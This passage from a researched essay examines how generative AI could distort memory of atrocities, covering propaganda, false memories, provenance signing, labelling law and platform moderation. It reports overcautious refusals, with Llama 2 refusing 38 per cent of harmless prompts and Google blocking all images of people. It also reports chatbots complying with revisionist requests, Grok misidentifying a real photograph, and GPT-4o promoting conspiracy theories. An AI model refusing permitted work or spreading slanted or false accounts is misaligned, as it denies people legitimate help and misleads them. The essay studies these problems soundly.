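Someone who accepts the objection can still argue that influence depends on fit, timing and repetition more than on volume. *Collective memories, propaganda and authoritarian political support*, a model by Belmonte and Rochlitz (2020), gives a reason why fit matters. A ruler reminds citizens of an earlier, chaotic attempt at democracy so that they will not revolt. In simplified form, it has these parts:

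- T is the state's revenue. The ruler pays E of it to the elite.
- γ is the share of the remainder that goes on propaganda. That leaves (T − E)(1 − γ) for roads, courts and other services that make citizens productive.
- A working democracy would spend all of T on such services, but chaos would destroy a share ξ of what citizens produce.
- w is the weight that citizens put on getting chaos instead of a working democracy. Propaganda raises it.

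Citizens leave the ruler in place as long as

(T − E)(1 − γ) ≥ T(1 − wξ)

Suppose the elite takes 20 per cent of revenue and propaganda takes 10 per cent of the rest. The left side is then 0.72T, so wξ has to be at least 0.28. If people remember a chaos that destroyed 70 per cent of output, the weight has to be at least 0.4. If it destroyed 35 per cent, the weight has to be at least 0.8, and if it destroyed less than 28 per cent, no weight is high enough. More propaganda cannot easily make up for the memory of a milder chaos, because it takes money from public services, which lowers the left side.

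Belmonte and Rochlitz assume in their model that propaganda raises w, and they do not test this assumption. They do find that autocracies with a chaotic democratic past put about 15 per cent more effort into propaganda than other autocracies, but that is a correlation. If the model is roughly right, a political actor gains more from choosing an atrocity that already frightens the audience than from publishing ten times as much about one that doesn't. Generative tools help more with publishing in volume than with choosing the atrocity. They can also tailor a story to each reader, but Velez and colleagues note that existing research finds only modest effects from this.

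The evidence on timing is somewhat stronger. Instrumentalisation aims at a near date, so an effect that fades within a month may still last long enough. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. They warn that people with recent openings may differ from the rest in other ways. In a side experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A party that releases a film five days before a vote would lose little of the effect by polling day.

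The evidence on whether repetition increases persuasion is mixed. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge a statement more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In 2021 Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber found that the second encounter adds the most and later ones add progressively less, though they used trivia rather than propaganda. Karell says that the effects of slanted summaries "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. *The Political Economy of Collective Memories* (Belmonte, 2018), an earlier version of the Russian study, found more votes for the government where local newspapers recalled the 1990s more intensively, but editors in loyal regions may print more of such material. The experiment with hints is evidence against compounding. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings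 for the argument saw it 2.4 times as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, and the effect did not grow from week to week.

### False memories from altered pictures

Altered photographs can change how people remember public events. In 2007 the psychologists Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus published a study in which 299 Italians looked at photographs of two protests. One was the famous picture of a man blocking a line of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and the other showed a peaceful march in Rome in 2003. Some participants saw versions to which the researchers had added crowds of onlookers in Beijing, or riot police and masked demonstrators in Rome. These participants remembered larger crowds in Beijing and a more violent march in Rome, and those who had seen the altered Rome picture were less inclined to join a future protest.

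People can also remember public events that never took place. In an experiment that Steven Frenda, Loftus and others published in 2013, 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate* saw doctored photographs of invented events, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. About half said they remembered the event, and 27 per cent said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely to remember the handshake, while liberals were more likely to remember an invented story that embarrassed George W. Bush. The readers chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the public, but the political pattern also suggests that people more readily remember invented events that fit their views.

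Both experiments used ordinary photo editing. In 2024 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested AI editing, showing 200 people a set of images and later showing them some of the images again. Those who saw them the second time as AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues showed 436 people deepfake clips from film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. About half of the participants falsely remembered the films, but a short written description produced false memories just as often, so video may not be necessary.

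These results apply only partly to atrocities. Hardly anyone alive remembers the killings of 1941, so a generated film about them has few memories to distort, although it may supply the images that viewers later picture when they hear of the event. False memory in the strict sense is a greater danger with recent crimes. A survivor who has watched generated scenes of an attack on her own town might unknowingly mix them into her testimony, and a defence lawyer could use that possibility against her even if she had not done so.

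### Dismissing authentic evidence

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. Because deepfakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit for which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". Makhortykh fears that Holocaust deniers will dismiss genuine recordings in this way. The attention objection does not apply here, because the liar does not need any particular fake to reach an audience.

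Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read such a denial from the politician. The denial won back more support than an apology or silence when the evidence was a written report, but made little difference when it was a video. The experiments predate current video generators, and people who can no longer tell generated clips from real ones may have less reason to trust video.

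Warnings about deepfakes can make the problem worse. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that people who had read one became more likely to call real political videos fake, and no better at spotting false ones. In an earlier experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, with about 2,000 people in Britain, a deepfake of Obama left more viewers uncertain than deceived. The uncertain viewers then trusted news on social media less.

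None of these experiments used evidence of an atrocity, but the same thing has happened with such evidence outside the laboratory. In October 2023 Netanyahu's office published photographs of babies whom Hamas had killed. A free online detector labelled one of them AI-generated, and many users shared the result. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, found no sign that AI had generated it. In August 2025 Grok's replies to users wrongly identified an Agence France-Presse photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as one from Yemen in 2018. In both cases a faulty AI tool gave people a reason to reject a real picture. Nobody has measured how many of them would have rejected it anyway. Many people believed Russian officials' claim that the Bucha massacre was staged, although that claim did not rely on AI.

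Older evidence is harder to dismiss as AI-generated. A photograph in a museum catalogue from 1960 predates image generators, and anyone who finds the catalogue can prove it. A phone video from a war today has no publication history from before generators existed, so victims of present and future atrocities are the most exposed to this kind of dismissal.

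## What could limit the harm

Software can also help a witness who filmed a recent attack show that the video is real. The fifth premise of the argument is that museums, historians and survivors' groups gain less from the new tools than political actors do. If that premise is wrong, people may be able to correct partisan history as easily as others produce it.

### Writing and sorting

Generative AI generally helps propagandists more than museums with writing, because museums have to check drafts more carefully. By Musser's formula, if a curator reviews drafts only 1.5 times as fast as she writes and can use half of them, each text costs about a third more than one she writes herself. The propagandist in the worked example could also use half of the drafts, but saved more than half the cost.

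*AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which almost 80 per cent of arts and cultural organisations had fewer website visits from searches in the first half of 2025. Major libraries have typically put less than 10 per cent of their collections online, and archives and museums even less, so AI companies cannot train their models on most of this material.

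AI appears to help with sorting evidence. *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar* (2026), a submission by Human Rights Myanmar to the UN Special Rapporteur, reports that UN investigators have used AI to process more than 28 million items of evidence. At a minute per item, one person working full time would need about 260 years to review them all, and a truth commission typically has only a year or two. In Sri Lanka, researchers searched for and read close to 6,000 documents by hand, according to the Oxford University Press blog. In Myanmar, the software also helps investigators connect army units to the burning of villages by comparing satellite data with leaked messages. The submission gives no error rate, which matters because nobody will notice if the software discards a relevant video.

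AI also helps to find and identify the dead. CADAL's *Research Reports* lists a case study on predicting where hidden graves lie in Mexico. Yad Vashem announced in November 2025 that it had recovered the names of five million Holocaust victims, and it hopes that AI will find up to 250,000 more in its records. The same year, the historian Jürgen Matthäus named the gunman in a famous photograph of a still unidentified man about to be shot at the edge of a pit in Ukraine. A reader had suspected that the gunman was his wife's uncle, a German schoolteacher called Jakobus Onnen, and volunteers used face recognition to compare the picture with family photographs. Matthäus also relied on ordinary archival work and called AI one tool among many.

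Speech-recognition researchers have worked since 2001 on programs that find spoken words in the Shoah Foundation's interviews, so that a historian of a small town doesn't have to watch hundreds of hours of video. The archiving group Mnemonic has searched its videos of the Syrian war for cluster bombs with software called VFRAME. Its developers had too few photographs of the weapons to train it, so they generated artificial ones from 3D models.

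Impunity Watch (2025), a human rights organisation, surveyed more than 40 uses of AI and similar technology in transitional justice on four continents and found no shared ethical standards. Victims bear most of the risk. Forgione and Mahadinah warn that an AI reconstruction of a missing person's face may shock the family even though its features are guesses. Repressive governments also benefit from sorting data. Myanmar's military reportedly combines a monitoring database with street cameras and internet surveillance to find the people who document its crimes.

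### Refusals

The earliest chance to intervene is when a user asks for the content. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for denial or propaganda, but in their audit, Ortu and colleagues found that models mostly complied when users asked for a revisionist version. Stricter refusals would affect only users of commercial models, because a campaign can download an open one.

Refusals also block legitimate users. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, including some about violent historical events. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent outright. Newer models do better, but a survivor describing a rape, or a lawyer translating a commander's call to kill, still uses the same words as someone who wants to threaten or incite. Nobody has measured how often models refuse these users.

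A company under pressure may also block a whole category of content. In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped it from generating any pictures of people and took about six months to begin restoring the feature.

Refusals do more harm than good when a government manipulates the memory of an atrocity. Chinese regulators already require models to refuse almost all of a set of forbidden questions, and this silences the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, among others. A refusal rule also cannot catch selective accounts, because a request for a speech about the crimes of 1943 looks innocent. A model would do more good by writing the speech and telling the user what the speech leaves out, although the user could ignore the note.

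Museums can restrict their own use of generative AI. Some have already generated pictures of how survivors might have looked as children. Jana Keck, a contributor to the volume by Lee and colleagues, thinks museums should not use image generators such as Midjourney to depict the Holocaust at all. If they do, she wants them to label speculative images clearly and document the model and data. She considers the phrase "with the help of AI" too vague. She suggests using drawings based on testimony instead, since people don't mistake drawings for photographs.

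### Signed records

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how people changed it. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers. It works as follows:

1. When somebody takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
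2. The camera puts the hash into a record with details such as the time, place and device, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each change, such as a crop.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses a public key, which matches the secret one, to confirm who signed.

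The signature proves that the file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the scene was real, since a person can photograph a staged scene or a screen. An archive can also sign its scans of old documents, but it still needs catalogues and historians to show that the originals are authentic.

Courts have accepted evidence of this kind. *eyeWitness to Atrocities*, an app that the International Bar Association launched in 2015, records the time and place of each picture and keeps a protected copy on a server. In 2018 a Congolese military court convicted two commanders of the FDLR, the militia named in the Rwandan network's hashtag, after prosecutors submitted photographs taken with the app.

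The record often disappears when somebody posts the file, because platforms compress pictures and videos and many discard the attached data in the process. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video that carried such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and YouTube put the notice in the description, where few would see it. When a platform strips the record from a genuine video, viewers lose the time, place, list of edits and proof of who signed it, and the video looks no different from one that never had a record. An invisible watermark can survive compression and point back to a copy of the record, but only if somebody has kept that copy.

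Signing can also harm witnesses. The details that make a video credible in court can lead the army to the person who filmed it. Human Rights Myanmar calls this a "documentation trap". If signed pictures become normal, officials may also dismiss unsigned ones, which will often come from people with old phones.

A government can digitally sign its own material as easily as anyone else. If a ministry publishes ten genuine photographs of one side's dead and withholds ten of the other's, all the signatures will be valid. Provenance records therefore protect survivors against forgery and false accusations of forgery, but do little against omission.

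### Labels in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative tools to put machine-readable marks in the output. Organisations that use the tools must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that these duties began on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. That law delayed only parts of the marking duty, and providers of tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

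The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the law count a realistic picture of an event that could plausibly have happened as a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive. For example, realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on public social media do not qualify for the lighter labelling rules for art and fiction. Creators outside the EU must also comply if they direct their posts at people there or publish them on the open internet. The Pakistani pages that invented Holocaust victims for money would probably fall under these rules, though a European regulator would struggle to find their owners.

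The labelling rules have large gaps, however. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity need not label them. An AI-written text needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A ministry can therefore publish a generated brochure about a massacre without a label once an official has edited it.

About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers who sign must mark pictures, sound and video in at least two ways, for example with signed data and an invisible watermark, and forbid users to strip the data. They must also give researchers and fact-checkers free access to a detector. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. Musser assumed that a propaganda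 post has about 40 tokens, so the rule exempts the kind of post that filled the Rwandan network's hashtags. Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve the marks on other people's posts, although the Commission encourages them to.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, close this last gap. AI services must add both a visible label and hidden data to generated content. Platforms must look for the hidden data, and they must label posts as suspected AI output if they find other traces of generation. Users can obtain content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a log for at least six months. Investigators could use that log to trace a fraudster, but the police could also use it to find someone who generated a picture of Tiananmen Square in 1989.

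Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. In an experiment that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw a label that named an AI as the author. Nearly all who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them just as much.

A government that breaks the labelling rules may face little penalty. The EU law covers public authorities that use AI, but each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own authorities. National bodies also do most of the enforcement. Poland's new AI office, reportedly the first in the EU to be fully set up, is part of the digital ministry, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Such an office would have to order another part of its own government to label a film. Even a labelled film could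 leave out some of the victims, because the label only discloses how the film was made.

### What platforms remove, pay for and recommend

Facebook and Twitter banned Holocaust denial in October 2020. The following summer, before ChatGPT was released, researchers for the UN and UNESCO collected almost 4,000 posts about the Holocaust from five platforms for the report *History under attack* (2022). Nearly half of those on Telegram, which did little moderation, denied or distorted the Holocaust, compared with 15 per cent on Twitter and nearly 10 per cent on Facebook, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls Findings ‘Urgent Wake-Up Call’*. Moderation probably explains part of the difference, but deniers may also have moved to Telegram because other platforms had banned them. If so, the bans reduced the audience for denial more than the amount of it.

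When platforms remove false material about atrocities, they can also destroy evidence. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 links to online material in its own reports and found that 11 per cent no longer worked, many of them links to videos of possible war crimes. In 2018 Facebook deleted a post by an American Anne Frank organisation because it showed starving, naked children in the Holocaust, and restored it after protests. Human Rights Myanmar wants an international rule requiring platforms to keep a copy of such material for investigators when they take it down. That would preserve evidence without keeping it public, though somebody would have to prevent hostile governments from demanding the copies.

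Withholding money, as the German memorials have asked platforms to do, is a more precise measure. It would remove the financial motive for inventing Auschwitz victims, with little effect on free speech, but it would not deter a ministry or a party, which pays to spread its message and expects no income from it.

Companies can also direct users to better sources. In about 2000, people who asked a search engine whether the Holocaust had happened often got denial sites, because trusted institutions had never thought to write a page that answered the question. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its website and later worked with Google to make it more prominent, as Lee and colleagues recount. The same method could fill data voids around smaller massacres. In his essay for Politik & Kultur, Makhortykh points out that heritage institutions compete for attention with websites whose operators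 know more about search rankings and have more money for promotion. Promoting "official" sources could make matters worse in a country whose ministry of culture runs the museums.

Moderators can do little about posts that are accurate but selective. They can delete a false death toll, but a page where people mourn one side's real victims every day breaks no rule, and a rule against it would be alarming.

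### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

An AI may be able to talk people out of a false account they already believe. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained why they believed it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

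A later trial tested the method on about 1,200 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories and found that it lowered their belief by about 16 per cent. Holocaust denial has a similar structure, since a denier must suppose that thousands of witnesses and officials conspired to invent the evidence. But participants in both trials had agreed to take part, and committed deniers may not volunteer or listen.

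Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and others reported three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards raised belief when told to argue for the theory as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it, and the ordinary version did nearly the same. This is some of the most direct evidence on the fifth premise, and it suggests that chatbot persuasion gives neither side an advantage. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs, but such a conversation has to be arranged.

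Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. The same instruction would not prevent selective history, because every account that Shu and colleagues tested was accurate, and the slanted ones still influenced readers. A good chatbot could help by supplying the facts that a slanted account leaves out, but it would need to have those facts, and the audits show that models often soften or omit them. A government can also instruct its national chatbot to "correct" people who believe that an atrocity happened.

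### Museums and archives beyond one government's reach

Independent institutions are the best protection against accurate but selective history, because their staff can exhibit what a minister leaves out. But governments can easily take control of them, as the changes at the museum in Gdańsk showed. In the United States, the president appoints most of the Holocaust Memorial Museum's governing council. In April 2025 Donald Trump dismissed several members whom Joe Biden had appointed, including Doug Emhoff, the husband of former vice-president Kamala Harris.

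Governments would be slower to change a memorial if its director's term outlasted a parliament and if survivors and historians could outvote officials on its board. Several governments can also share control so that none decides alone. Eleven countries jointly supervise the Arolsen Archives in Germany, which hold records on about 17.5 million victims of Nazi persecution.

Copies abroad protect records even when a government seizes the originals. In 2005 investigators in Guatemala found the archive of the former National Police, which held roughly 80 million pages, some about people who disappeared during the civil war. The University of Texas later put millions of scanned pages online, and the Swiss Federal Archives keep a copy. When the Guatemalan authorities removed the archive's director in 2018, they could not withdraw the scans. Hashes would let readers confirm that nobody had altered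 a page since it was copied, and AI could let relatives who have only a name search the scans.

Independent curators can also be selective, and donors have political interests. A museum could reduce this risk by publishing a dated record of every change to its permanent exhibition and the reason for it. Outsiders could then check whether a name was removed shortly before an election, the kind of comparison that the counterfactual test for instrumentalisation requires.
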